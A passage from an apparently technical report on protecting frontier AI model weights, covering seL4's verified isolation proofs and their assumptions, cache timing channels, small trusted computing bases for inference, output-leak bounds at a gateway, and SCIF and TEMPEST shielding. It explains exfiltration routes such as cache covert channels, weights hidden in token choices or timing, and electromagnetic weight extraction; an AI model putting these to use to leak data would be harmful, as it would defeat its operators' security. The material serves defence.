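Confidentiality is harder to define, because a program can learn a secret without reading it. A kernel call might succeed or fail depending on another program's data, for example. *seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) proves a form of noninterference. The researchers divide the system into partitions, each with its own programs and memory, and write down which partition may send information to which. They then compare two possible states of the machine, *s* and *t*:

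if *s* and *t* look the same to *P* and to all of *P*'s permitted sources, then *s*ₙ and *t*ₙ look the same to *P*

Here *P* is any partition, *s*ₙ and *t*ₙ are the states after *n* steps, and the permitted sources include the scheduler, which decides which partition runs next. If two machines differ only in the weights they hold, and the policy gives the weights no route to the network driver, then the state visible to the driver is the same on both machines. The driver therefore can't obtain any information about the weights, however it is written.

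A policy can also let information flow from the weights to the checker and from the checker to the driver, but not directly from the weights to the driver. A host that has to send out answers would use this kind of policy. The proof then guarantees that nothing bypasses the checker, but not that the checker works correctly. If the checker passes on stolen weights disguised as an answer, the kernel will deliver them.

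Murray and colleagues assumed a strong attacker who knows all the code and controls every program that runs after the system has started, but they also restricted how the system may work. Partitions take turns on a fixed timetable, drivers must poll their devices because the kernel delivers no device interrupts, and nobody can remove a channel between partitions once the system is running.

The last restriction came from a leak that the proof exposed. The kernel destroys an object when the last capability to it disappears, so a program that deleted its own capability might detect whether another partition still had one. The team prevented this by requiring a spare copy of each such capability in a place that no program can reach. According to Murray and colleagues, some of the leaks surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years.

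### What the proofs cost

Klein and colleagues added up the work in 2014:

| Task | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proving that the C code matches the specification | 20.5, including 9 for general tools and methods |
| Verifying a faster route for short messages | 0.4 |
| Proving integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Checking the machine code | 2 |
| Modelling how a system hands out capabilities | 2 |

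The total effort is about 31 person-years. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the 2009 version had 8,700 lines of C, of which the team verified 7,500 with a proof of 200,000 lines. The confidentiality proof added 27,756 lines. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had reached 480,000 lines. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) put the proofs at more than a million lines, by which time they covered several kinds of processor.

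The kernel and its correctness proof cost $362 per line of code. Klein and colleagues thought that repeating the work on a new kernel would cost a team $127 per line, because the tools now existed. They compared this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security certification that relies less on proof.

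Linux has about 32 million lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines, and verifying them at $127 each would cost $4 billion. The true figure would probably be much higher, and the proof would be out of date before anyone finished it. Even in seL4, one redesign of the scheduler took nine person-months to verify again. Verification reduces speed only a little, however. In 2014, the verified code path for short messages took 227 processor cycles, compared with 188 for the fastest unverified version.

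### Which processors the proofs cover

Each proof applies to particular processors and settings. The table combines seL4's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements. A "no" means the project lists no completed proof.

| Processor | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No |
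| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except the fast message route | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | Yes, except the fast message route | No | No |

The entry for machine code on RISC-V, an open processor design, comes from Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. In hypervisor mode, the kernel can run a complete guest system such as Linux inside a partition.

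The weakest row matters most for AI companies because many of their hosts use Intel or AMD processors. On those processors, seL4 follows its specification, but no proof shows that the specification protects confidentiality. The seL4 project has completed a confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. That work was difficult because some registers can keep one program's data after the kernel switches to another, and Barry (2026) says these registers required new proof techniques. But the verified platform is the Jetson TX2, a small NVIDIA module for robots and other devices, not a server.

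Proof coverage is growing. In 2024 the seL4 project counted 18 of its 32 configurations as verified and aimed to verify at least 90%. *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025) describes work to extend the proofs to many more platforms with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

### The assumptions against a state attacker

An OC5 attacker has little reason to look for a bug in the verified code when he can attack something the proofs assume. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions, and Murray and colleagues add several for confidentiality.

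The most serious assumption for an AI host concerns direct memory access, or DMA. Network cards, disks and accelerators normally read and write the host's memory without going through the processor. The proofs assume that such devices are absent or behave well. AI servers have many of them, and a compromised network card could read the weights or overwrite the kernel. Most servers have an IOMMU, a circuit that restricts which memory each device can reach, but none of seL4's verified configurations covers the code that controls it. Operators should still use one, but they would be relying on unverified code that an attacker would target. The alternative is to verify the driver of every device with direct access, which would be a huge task for a modern accelerator.

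The proofs also assume a single processor core, while a server processor has dozens. When several cores run kernel code at once, their steps can interleave in ways that the proofs do not cover, and people have found defects in seL4's multicore version. The seL4 project plans a verified multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel. In the meantime, an operator could use only one core and perhaps give the host very little work.

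The seL4 proofs apply only after about 1,200 lines of boot code have put the kernel into a correct starting state. They don't cover that code or show that the machine loaded the right kernel. An attacker who controls the firmware, or the small management computer on the motherboard, could load an altered copy. Signed firmware and remote attestation are meant to prevent this, so the operator has to trust them too. On Arm, about 340 more lines of hand-written assembly have been carefully reviewed by people but not proved correct.

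The proofs all depend on the hardware working as documented and on nobody having tampered with it. A state could violate these conditions by altering a chip before delivery, exploiting a design error it has found and kept secret, or physically attacking the memory, as researchers did with interposers in 2025. No software proof protects against these attacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the intended setting as a physically secured machine with trusted hardware. SL5 has to supply that setting by other means.

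The kernel's proofs also leave a gap between the kernel and the programs that run on it. A company that wants to verify its answer checker needs precise facts about each kernel call. For example, it needs to know that receiving a message leaves the waiting program's other data unchanged. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains that the reference manual describes such behaviour in English, but nobody had proved that the formal specification agrees. The first of these proofs were almost complete in 2026. Until they are finished, a proof about a program on seL4 has to assume these facts.

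More work of the same kind would close some of these gaps. Klein's team had proved an earlier version of the boot code correct, and other researchers have verified assembly code. Proofs about software cannot remove the hardware assumption, however.

### Time protection

The confidentiality proof covers memory and registers but not how long operations take. Processors keep recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories that programs share. Suppose a program with access to the weights wants to send a secret to the network driver. To send a 1, it fills part of the cache, and to send a 0, it leaves the cache alone. The driver then times how long it takes to read its own memory. If the reads are slow, the other program has pushed the driver's data out of the cache, so the bit was a 1. Neither program has accessed the other's memory, so no capability check fails.

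Time protection is a set of changes to seL4 that aims to prevent this. The kernel has two methods, because some hardware can be divided and some can't:

- The large caches that serve several cores can be split. Each area of memory uses particular parts of the cache, so the kernel can give two partitions areas that never compete. Ordinary processors allow only a fixed number of equal shares, which wastes memory.
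- The small caches and prediction circuits inside a core are too small to split, so the kernel has to wipe them whenever it switches partitions. Wiping takes longer if there is more to clean up, which would itself reveal something, so the kernel then waits until a fixed time before it lets the next partition run.

Qian Ge and colleagues at UNSW Sydney tested this on real processors in work published in 2018 and 2019. In Sison's summary, the measured leaks shrank where the hardware gave the kernel the controls it needed, and the waiting step worked well in software. But the x86 and Arm processors they tested had no way to wipe many of the circuits inside a core, and some of those circuits couldn't be switched off, so some leaks were impossible to close. On x86, the kernel also couldn't wipe the smallest cache without wiping all the larger ones, which was too slow.

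The UNSW group and ETH Zurich have since added the missing controls to Cheshire, an experimental RISC-V platform. One new instruction, fence.t, wipes everything inside a core and waits until a set time. The larger cache can be divided into shares of different sizes, and the kernel can wipe each share separately. This shows that manufacturers could build such hardware, but companies can't buy servers that have it.

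The proof that seL4 enforces time protection is still in progress. In *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, Liang (2025) worked on one missing piece, proving that the C code touches only the memory addresses specified in the higher-level design. Sison reports that hardware controls also make the proof easier. Without a wipe instruction, the kernel has to push old data out of the cache by loading new data, and proving that this works requires knowing the manufacturer's exact rule for what the cache discards.

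As with other side channels, the likely target is an encryption key, not the weights. For example, at 100 bits per second, a 256-bit key would leak in less than three seconds. Keeping keys off the host removes most of the danger, as does putting the network driver on a separate machine, where it shares no cache with the programs that handle weights. Murray and colleagues thought nobody could eliminate timing channels on ordinary hardware, and that the realistic aim was to make them slow enough for the risk at hand.

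### The helicopter trial

DARPA tested seL4 against human attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers moved its mission computer's software onto seL4 and split it into separate components. They left the camera software on Linux but confined that Linux system to a virtual machine with few capabilities.

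Professional attackers then received full control of the Linux system, as if they had already broken in. They could crash it, but they couldn't escape it or disturb the flight. The design is encouraging for AI companies because the engineers didn't have to verify or replace all the old software. They only had to separate it from the critical parts.

The trial is weaker evidence about secrecy, because the attackers were trying to interfere with the helicopter, which tests integrity. Leaking a key slowly through a cache would not require disrupting its flight. The attackers also had far fewer people and far less time and money than an OC5 operation would.

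### Other verified systems

Other projects have filled some of seL4's gaps. Yale University's CertiKOS kernel has proofs that cover several processor cores running at once. Columbia University's SeKVM is a modified version of KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Its developers moved the code that protects virtual machines' memory into a small component and verified that component on multicore Arm processors. The rest of Linux can therefore be faulty without exposing a virtual machine's data. Researchers at Columbia and Arm used similar methods on an early version of Arm's realm management monitor, the firmware that separates confidential virtual machines on newer Arm chips.

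"Verified" can mean much less than it does for these systems. INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial operating system, has a machine-checked confidentiality proof, but Murray and colleagues note that the proof applies to a hand-written model of the kernel, which only an informal argument connects to the code. *Sanctorum* (Lebedev, Hogan and colleagues, 2018) presents a small monitor that protects enclaves, or isolated programs, from the operating system. The operating system still decides which memory and cores each program gets, and the monitor refuses any decision that would break the isolation. The monitor's design follows a verified specification, but its code has no proof. A company choosing such a system has to check whether the proof covers the code or only a model or specification.

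### Whether AI can make proofs cheaper

Proof writing suits AI unusually well, because nobody has to trust the author. A small program checks every step and rejects a wrong proof, however convincing it looks. By contrast, a subtle mistake or deliberate backdoor in AI-written code may pass every test.

AI could greatly reduce the work of verifying a kernel. Klein and colleagues estimated that a new kernel like seL4 would take eight person-years, six of them for verification. If AI did nine-tenths of that verification, the total would fall below three person-years, not much more than an unverified kernel would take. AI could matter even more for maintenance. Multicore operation and the IOMMU code remain unverified largely because each would take scarce experts a long time to verify, and every later change to the kernel requires more work on the proofs.

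But the checker can't determine whether a specification matches what the company intended, so people still have to read it. seL4's specification was 4,970 lines long in 2013, more than half the length of the C code. The security property is much shorter but easy to misread, since a reader might take "confidentiality" to include timing. AI also can't prove anything useful about a cache or an accelerator whose manufacturer keeps its behaviour secret.

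## Running inference on a small trusted computing base

A kernel like seL4 is only one layer of the software that runs a model. An inference server also needs firmware, accelerator drivers, math libraries and a program that schedules users' requests. A bug in any layer that can read the weights may expose them, even if the kernel has no bugs. A verified kernel is therefore only useful if the company can keep most of the other software away from the weights, or at least control what it can send out.

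### The code in an inference server

The table lists the layers of a typical server from the bottom up.

| Layer | What it does | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Starts the machine and its devices | 29,822 lines for OpenSBI, a small open example for RISC-V processors; makers of ordinary servers mostly keep theirs closed |
| Hypervisor | Separates virtual machines | Part of Linux on many servers |
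| Kernel | Controls the processor and memory | 42.6 million lines for Linux, including its drivers |
| GPU driver | Sets up the GPU and gives it work | 6.35 million lines for AMD's, which is part of the Linux total |
| GPU firmware | Runs the GPU's internal control processors | Mostly closed |
| Compute libraries | Multiply matrices and perform similar operations | Mostly closed for NVIDIA's GPUs |
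| Serving software | Reads prompts, groups them and returns answers | Open source in the case of vLLM, but with many outside dependencies |

Heiser (2026), one of seL4's creators, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code. By that rule, a server that uses only a tenth of Linux would still have about 4,000 to 13,000 bugs. Most of them are harmless, and Heiser counts only about ten critical exploits a year for Linux. The rule would be less reliable for AMD's driver, because much of that code is automatically generated lists of hardware addresses.

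The serving software may be a bigger danger than its size suggests, because it has to handle the model directly and read whatever users send. An attacker can therefore try to exploit it with a prompt, without first breaking into another machine.

Confidential computing on the host's processor removes some of these layers, but fewer than the name implies. Kleen and Reshetova's *Intel Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification* states that the main aim of Intel's TDX is to remove the need for a virtual machine to trust the host or its hypervisor. The virtual machine still has its own operating system, usually Linux, so a company that runs its inference software there removes the host's copy of Linux from the trusted computing base but must still trust the virtual machine's copy.

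### What SL5 asks of operating systems

Neither RAND's benchmarks nor the SL5 draft requires a verified kernel.

RAND's requirements become specific at SL3, where the company must keep a read-only reference copy of all software that affects the security of the weights and frequently compare the running software with it. At SL4, every device with sensitive access needs an operating system that gives attackers far fewer openings than a standard one. RAND's examples are Chromebooks, Qubes OS (which separates tasks into virtual machines) and Bottlerocket (a reduced system for running containers). All three still use Linux, so RAND was asking for a smaller and better configured system rather than a different kind of kernel.

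SL4 also requires evidence of how each program was built, and the company has to check everything the program depends on. Hardware needs an audit of its source code, and RAND described network cards and GPUs as a particularly large gap. At SL5, RAND adds formal verification, but only for hardware critical to the weights' security, such as the interface between the protected machines and the outside world.

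The draft by Thiergart and colleagues relies on a rule that a Weight Enclave runs only a minimal set of signed and approved software. The underlying NIST control lets a company apply its list of approved software to individual drivers and kernel functions as well as whole programs, but the draft doesn't require this. It leaves the host's startup checks to existing government frameworks. It names no operating system, and the only software it applies verification to is the fused kernels that run on accelerators.

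The accelerators that the draft calls for would make the host's kernel matter much less, but companies can't buy them yet, and the draft doesn't specify what the host should run in the meantime.

A European standard for operating systems in ordinary products may include formal verification as a way to reduce security risks. Andronick, who worked on seL4's proofs, reported in September 2026 that the standard's drafters had accepted three proposals to include it. The standard supports the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and was not yet final.

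### A GPU driver in its own virtual machine

The least disruptive way to use a verified kernel is to put it underneath the existing software. MITRE, a US research organisation, notes in its guidance on embedded devices that a verified microkernel can act as a hypervisor and run an ordinary operating system in isolation. The helicopter trial used seL4 this way.

An inference server could keep the checker and the network driver from the earlier seL4 example and run a Linux virtual machine in place of the program that uses the weights. The virtual machine would contain the GPU driver, the compute libraries and the serving software, and its answers could leave only through the checker.

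The design doesn't protect the weights from the GPU driver. The driver controls what the GPU runs and which memory it can use, so an attacker who controls the driver can make the GPU copy the weights out. Confidential computing on the GPU can prevent this, but then the chip, rather than the kernel, protects the weights. Without confidential computing, everything in the Linux compartment can read the weights, and the kernel only ensures that whatever leaves the compartment goes through the checker.

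This is still useful because an attacker with full control of the Linux compartment would have to disguise the weights as answers, and the checker could limit how fast he sends them out. For that guarantee, the company has to trust the processor, startup code, kernel, checker and IOMMU, but not the millions of lines of code in the compartment.

The guarantee also depends on data having no other way to leave the GPU. In large installations, network cards often read GPU memory directly to save time, and GPUs exchange data over links that the host doesn't control. A model that needs many servers would have to use such connections, so the boundary would have to surround the whole group of servers, and a kernel on each host couldn't enforce it.

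There is also much less finished software for a microkernel than for Linux. In a keynote, Heiser (2025) called a microkernel the "assembly language of operating systems" because it leaves file systems, memory managers and drivers for others to build. Trustworthy Systems is trying to extend seL4's proofs to LionsOS, a complete operating system built on the kernel. In March 2026, the group received a grant to build the missing connection between the kernel's specification and proofs about the programs that run on it.

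### An accelerator that doesn't trust the host

In a second design, only the accelerator decrypts the weights, and the host just forwards encrypted data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the accelerator has to disable debugging tools and performance counters while it works, because these could reveal the protected data.

If the company only wants to protect the weights, the host can also read the prompts, turn them into tokens, decide which request to run next and turn the answers back into text. None of these tasks requires access to the weights, so the serving software's scheduler and the host's operating system can stay outside the trusted computing base.

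The accelerator also has to protect the intermediate results that a language model stores to avoid reprocessing earlier text. Serving software often moves some of these results to the host's memory when the accelerator's memory is full. They come from multiplying the weights by known inputs, so they can reveal the weights in the same way as a composition attack. The accelerator has to either keep them in its own memory or encrypt them before they leave.

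The accelerator, its firmware, the programs that run on it, and the service that releases the decryption key remain trusted. A verified kernel on the host adds little to the secrecy of the weights here. It may be more useful inside the accelerator, where a small control processor manages the protected memory. Google has tried something similar with CantripOS, an open-source system based on seL4 that Leffler presented at a seL4 event. CantripOS runs machine-learning programs and uses a separate security processor to check software before it starts. It was designed for small devices, and a data-centre accelerator would need far more complex software.

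### TeeM3 and other small designs

*TeeM3* (Asmussen, Haas and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that moves protection out of both the processor and the accelerator. The prototype divides a chip into tiles, each containing a processor core, an accelerator or memory. A small circuit at the edge of each tile blocks all communication except over channels the system has set up.

The operating system first loads a program and creates its channels. Once the circuits lock, the operating system can't change the channels or read the program's memory. A separate tile checks the running software and can attest to it. The operating system can still stop the program and reset its tile, so a hostile operating system can interrupt the service but can't read its secrets.

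This suits AI hardware because the same circuit can protect any kind of accelerator. A protected program also runs on its own core, which prevents many of the side channels that arise when programs share a core.

Protection added less than 5% to the running time of three tasks that used encryption and hashing accelerators, mostly from starting and stopping. A database showed no slowdown. In tests designed to find the worst case, protection slowed access to main memory by less than 1.5%, but slowed access to fast on-chip memory by up to 20%. The on-chip slowdown may matter more for AI, because accelerators rely heavily on fast memory.

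Asmussen and colleagues also compared the software that each system has to trust for secrecy:

| System | Lines of source code | Machine instructions |
|---|---|---|
| TeeM3 | Up to 112,824 | 72,587 |
| M3, the system it extends | Up to 70,588 | 248,308 |
| Keystone | 71,825 | 3,776,872 |

They prefer to count instructions because TeeM3 uses only a fraction of the libraries included in its line count. By that measure, Keystone is 52 times larger than TeeM3. The comparison is probably unfair to Keystone, a framework for building protected programs on RISC-V processors. Nearly all of its instructions come from its firmware, OpenSBI. The count implies about 126 instructions per line of OpenSBI code, compared with fewer than two for Keystone's security monitor, so the firmware file may include other software. Without the firmware, Keystone's monitor and runtime come to only 20,551 instructions,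 though a real system needs some firmware.

TeeM3 is a prototype that runs on reprogrammable chips and is intended for robots, medical devices and cars, not AI servers. Its threat model excludes attacks that measure power use, and TeeM3 protects against physical attacks on memory only if the designer adds encryption. Asmussen and colleagues think server makers could adopt parts of the idea, for example by adding a similar lock to the IOMMU. A server's operating system could then set up the connection between a processor and an accelerator but couldn't change it afterwards.

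*Minimizing Trust with Exclusively-Used Physically-Isolated Hardware* (2022) takes a similar approach with a machine whose parts communicate only by messages. A few simple, formally verified circuits let a program confirm that nobody else is using the parts it has reserved. The machine's operating system, OctopOS, has no central kernel that every program must trust. This design is a useful alternative to seL4 because the proofs cover small circuits and the operating system can be much less trustworthy.

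Sanctorum, the small monitor by Lebedev and colleagues, protects programs on processors whose cores they share with other software. It clears a core before another program can use it, and on the processor it was written for, it also divides up the shared cache. It relies on the hardware to keep other devices out of protected memory, and it doesn't defend against physical tampering with that memory. Lebedev and colleagues also assume that a protected program won't leak its secrets. This assumption is the hardest to meet for an inference server, because the program that holds the weights also has to send answers to outsiders.

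### Apple's and Google's private AI services

The largest systems of this kind protect users' data. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips and a reduced operating system derived from iOS and macOS. Apple left out remote login and general debugging tools so that its administrators can't see users' requests. The user's device sends requests only to servers whose software is listed in a public log, and outside researchers can inspect that software.

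Google followed with Private AI Compute in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on TPUs, and Google similarly promises that not even the company can see the user's data.

Both services show that a large company can run AI models without giving its own staff ordinary access to the servers. This would also help against insiders who want the weights. But as Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain, a system can protect data without protecting weights, and vice versa. Apple or Google could keep an unencrypted copy of a model on an office server without breaking its promise to users.

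The attacker is also different, because any user may be trying to steal the weights. The weights stay on the server for months and influence every answer, whereas a user's data passes through once and the user is entitled to see everything that comes out.

### A sealed device that returns only tokens

A third design is the sealed device that RAND proposed for models in regular service, a variant of the hardware security module. Ordinary hardware security modules hold the signing keys of root certificate authorities, the organisations that ultimately vouch for the identity of websites. RAND cited these modules as evidence that a service can use a very sensitive secret at scale without letting anyone read it. RAND wanted the hardware itself to enforce the limits on each request, because an attacker who can get a malicious program signed could bypass a signature check.

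The device would also need an enclosure that resists advanced physical attacks. RAND specified "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, which is presumably a mistake, because that standard has only four levels. RAND also said the standard might not be enough and recommended asking national security agencies for advice.

In this design, the company has to trust the circuits, their manufacturer, the enclosure and the process that loads the weights. The device doesn't need a general-purpose operating system, which removes most of the layers in the table at the start. But it would be much harder to build than a normal security module. A signing key fits in a tiny chip, while Kimi K3 needs at least eight of NVIDIA's B300 accelerators. The enclosure would have to surround all of them and their connections while still allowing enough power and cooling. Model designs also change every few months, so a circuit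 built for one model might be useless for the next.

RAND left several questions open, including how devices would exchange weights when a company needs more copies and how much flexibility the owner could have without creating a leak.

A company could get some of the same benefit by putting ordinary accelerators in a protected room and allowing only one connection to the outside, through a small gateway that accepts prompts and returns tokens. RAND's SL4 benchmark already includes a similar measure, with simple hardware such as an FPGA (a chip whose circuits the owner can configure) on every outside connection.

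The gateway never has to read the weights, so the company can keep it simple. It could run on seL4 instead of custom hardware. A gateway needs only one processor core and a few devices, which fits the assumptions behind seL4's proofs much better than a server full of GPUs does. An seL4 gateway would be more exposed to software attacks than an FPGA, but easier to change.

### What a proof can promise about the weights

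Digital signatures are designed so that even a large number of them won't reveal the signing key held in a security module. No AI device can offer equivalent protection for a model's weights, because the model's answers always reveal something about them.

This rules out the strongest kind of proof. Under strict noninterference, an outsider would see the same thing whatever the secret was. Applied to inference, this means that

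answer(*W*, *x*) = answer(*W*′, *x*)

for every prompt *x* and any two sets of weights *W* and *W*′. A system with this property would give the same answers with a frontier model as with random numbers, so it would be useless. The confidentiality policy described for seL4 gets around this by allowing information to flow through a checker, but it doesn't limit how much.

A more realistic property is that the system reveals nothing beyond the correct answers:

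if answer(*W*, *x*) = answer(*W*′, *x*) for every prompt *x* that users send, then everything else outsiders can observe is also the same for *W* and *W*′

Letting only the correct answer leave the server would prevent an attacker who controls the server from hiding weights in the wording of responses, their timing, or error messages. But proving that this restriction holds would require verifying that the whole chain of software and hardware calculates the right answer. That chain includes the compute libraries and the GPU, the parts outsiders know least about.

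The specification would also have to define exactly which answer is correct, which is difficult because machines round differently. If 2% of tokens had two acceptable choices, an attacker could still hide up to 0.02 bits per token. A company could avoid this by fixing the order of every calculation, though the model might run slower.

The other option is to prove only a limit on the amount of information that leaves. If a system can produce *N* different outputs, then one output can reveal at most log₂ *N* bits about the weights. For an answer of *n* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* possible tokens, this gives

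leak ≤ *n* × log₂ *V*

With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits, so a 1,000-token answer can reveal at most 17,000 bits, or about 2 KB.

This limit is much easier to prove because it concerns only the gateway. The proof has to show that the gateway lets through nothing except a certain number of valid tokens. The limit holds even if every other program in the room, including the GPU driver and the serving software, is faulty or hostile, as long as data has no other way out.

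However, the limit is very loose because it treats every answer as if it consisted entirely of stolen weights. Like any cap on output, it suits only models whose users need little output, and it can't protect a 256-bit encryption key, which would fit in 16 tokens.

How much information an interface can leak depends heavily on what it returns. Some interfaces return the model's score for every possible next token, as well as the token it chose. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and 16 bits per score, that is about 2.1 million bits for each token generated, more than 120,000 times the limit for the token alone. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows such scores. For SL4, RAND suggests changing outputs slightly at random, but a company that wants a provable limit would do better not to return the scores.

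Timing has to count as output too, because an outsider who can distinguish 1,000 different delays can get about ten more bits from each answer. RAND's SL5 benchmark requires that the time a calculation takes not depend on the values of the weights. This is difficult for models that use different experts for different tokens, because the weights determine which experts run. They also affect the length of an answer. A gateway could instead release tokens at fixed times and send meaningless ones when the model has none ready, though this would slow responses somewhat and use more bandwidth.

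Neither kind of proof prevents distillation, which needs only correct answers.

### Training, fine-tuning and interpretability

Inference is the easiest case because the program changes slowly and its outputs are small. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left training, fine-tuning and interpretability research out of their design.

If researchers run part of fine-tuning outside the protected system, more information has to leave it. RAND's SL3 benchmark suggests an interface with two functions. The first takes an input in numerical form and returns the output of the model's final layer. The second takes gradients, which indicate how that output should change, and returns the corresponding gradients for the input. Researchers can then improve whatever produces the input without reading the weights.

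These results are much larger than a token. If the model represents each token with 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, every gradient is about 16 KB. Fewer than four million gradients would add up to the 62 GB that might be enough to steal a 1 TB model. An attacker would need more if the results overlapped, but training involves so many calculations that four million wouldn't look unusual. RAND would therefore allow only trusted researchers to use this interface.

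A safer option is to do all the fine-tuning inside the trusted computing base and release only a few measurements. Even then, the company has to restrict the loss function, the formula that measures how badly the model is doing. Otherwise, a researcher could choose a formula whose value is the first weight, then one whose value is the second, and so on. For its sealed device, RAND wanted limits strict enough that all the requests in the device's normal lifetime, taken together, couldn't reveal the weights. Nobody has worked out how to set such limits for realistic fine-tuning.

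Interpretability research could use a similar budget. Suppose the gateway allows each approved program to return 1 KB, and researchers run 1,000 programs a day. Even if every result consisted of stolen weights, removing 62 GB would take about 170 years. The budget would let researchers run complicated programs that nobody has formally verified, but they would have to plan their work around very small results. Many existing methods save a model's internal values for later study, and researchers would have to keep those files behind the gateway.

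Training a frontier model is the workload least suited to a small trusted computing base, because it uses thousands of accelerators, fast connections between them, and software that engineers keep changing. Even on an isolated network, a large amount of unverified software will be able to read the weights, so the security of the weights will depend mainly on the network's boundary, including its walls, cables and staff.

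## Buildings, electromagnetic leakage and the hardware supply chain

The isolated network in the SL5 draft protects the weights only if attackers cannot physically reach the machines, pick up their signals from outside or tamper with them before delivery. For the building, Thiergart and colleagues start from the US government's rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where officials handle some of the country's most secret intelligence. ICD 705 sets out the basic rules, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) gives builders the details.

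### From the fence to the rack

Fences, guards and locked outer doors give staff a chance to notice an intruder before he reaches the protected rooms, which the draft calls Red Zones. Every machine with a network path to the protected models must be in a Red Zone.

A Red Zone is a closed shell of walls, floor and ceiling. The government's standard wall has three layers of plasterboard on studs, with sound insulation between them. Builders add steel mesh or plywood if secret material is kept outside safes and the site has no outer layers of security. Duct openings larger than 96 square inches (about 620 square centimetres) generally need steel bars or a grille to stop people climbing through. The draft bans windows unless a safety code requires them.

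People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, with sensors that detect anyone following someone else in. ICD 705 only recommends a vestibule where practical, but Thiergart and colleagues require a mantrap at every entrance and exit. They ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones inside, and staff must remove or disable the wireless parts of any equipment.

Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is left in the open, or within 15 minutes if staff lock it in safes before leaving. Staff can't lock a running server in a safe, so the five-minute rule presumably applies to an AI data hall.

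The draft requires cables that carry Weight Enclave traffic out of a Red Zone to run through hardened conduit with alarms, even if the traffic is encrypted. The government requires this only for unencrypted traffic. The stricter rule looks sensible after the cryptographic discoveries of December 2026, because a spy who can't reach a cable can't record its traffic and decrypt it later.

The innermost barrier is a shielded metal rack around the machines that process the protected models. It keeps electromagnetic signals in.

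### How machines leak information

Any electronic device emits weak radio signals as its currents change, and those changes depend on the data it is processing. The US government calls this leakage, and the measures against it, TEMPEST.

NSA's *TEMPEST*, a declassified history, traces the discovery of electromagnetic leakage to the Second World War. A researcher at Bell Labs was testing an encryption machine when he noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory jumped each time the machine moved a step. He could read the original message from the jumps. The army doubted that this would work outside a laboratory, so Bell's engineers set up in a building about 80 feet from one of the army's code centres in New York. They recorded signals for an hour and recovered about 75% of the text within another three or four hours.

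Wires carry such signals further. In 1951 the CIA read text from the same type of machine a quarter of a mile down a signal line. Power lines leak information too. In some cipher machines, the supply voltage changed slightly with the number of rotors turning. An SL5 building therefore needs both shielded walls and equipment that smooths its power supply.

Bell Labs proposed three remedies, which engineers still use: shielding the machine, filtering its wires, and masking its signals with others. Under an early US policy, sites that couldn't control the surrounding 200 feet were to mask their signals by running at least ten teleprinters at once.

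A data centre has thousands of accelerators running at once, which should also make it harder to isolate one chip's signals. But researchers are getting better at attacking chips that do many calculations in parallel. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from a small NVIDIA module's Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication in language models. Earlier attacks had targeted only a GPU's general-purpose cores.

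Researchers held a probe just above the exposed chip while it ran a tiny image-processing network on known inputs. For each possible value of a weight, they predicted how the chip's energy use would vary from one input to the next. The value whose predictions best matched the measurements was probably the right one. Because a network uses each weight many times, they could combine several measurements of the same weight and needed fewer recordings.

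In a separate test, which they describe as exploratory, they detected leakage through glass from a desktop GPU running a language model 100 centimetres away. Recovering billions of weights from a signal is much harder than detecting it, and a spy outside an SL5 building would seldom know the model's inputs, so an encryption key is a more realistic target.

### What 100 decibels means

Thiergart and colleagues want the racks to meet NSA specification 94-106, which they summarise as 100 decibels (dB) of attenuation for frequencies from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. Decibels measure a ratio:

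attenuation in dB = 10 × log₁₀ (power without the shield ÷ power with the shield)

A 100 dB shield lets through one ten-billionth of a signal's power. In open air, power falls with the square of the distance, so the shield has the same effect as moving the receiver 100,000 times further away, for example from one metre to 100 kilometres.

The government doesn't require this much of every SCIF (a room for handling classified intelligence). Under ICD 705, a TEMPEST specialist decides whether a particular room needs shielding. According to Strategic Solutions Unlimited's *What is TEMPEST?*, the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a memo in 2022 requiring shielding in future SCIFs, then withdrew the memo. Adamo Security, another company in the field, reports that the Navy has required shielding in its new and renovated SCIFs since July 2023. A 2025 handout from the builder DAVIS Construction lists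 a shielding minimum of 40 dB under new ICD 705 guidelines. An older NSA specification, listed in Interference Technology's *RFI Shielding Principles* (2015), required about 50 dB across most frequencies.

| Attenuation | Share of the power that gets through | Equivalent increase in distance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times |
| 50 dB | 1 in 100,000 | About 300 times |
| 100 dB | 1 in 10 billion | 100,000 times |

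Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether racks need the full 100 dB or could meet a weaker requirement. Distance weakens the accidental leakage that reaches a spy. If a spy can only just detect a chip's signal from one metre away, a fence that keeps them 100 metres away weakens the signal as much as 40 dB of shielding would. Decibels add up, so walls that provide another 40 dB would bring the total to 80 dB before counting the racks.

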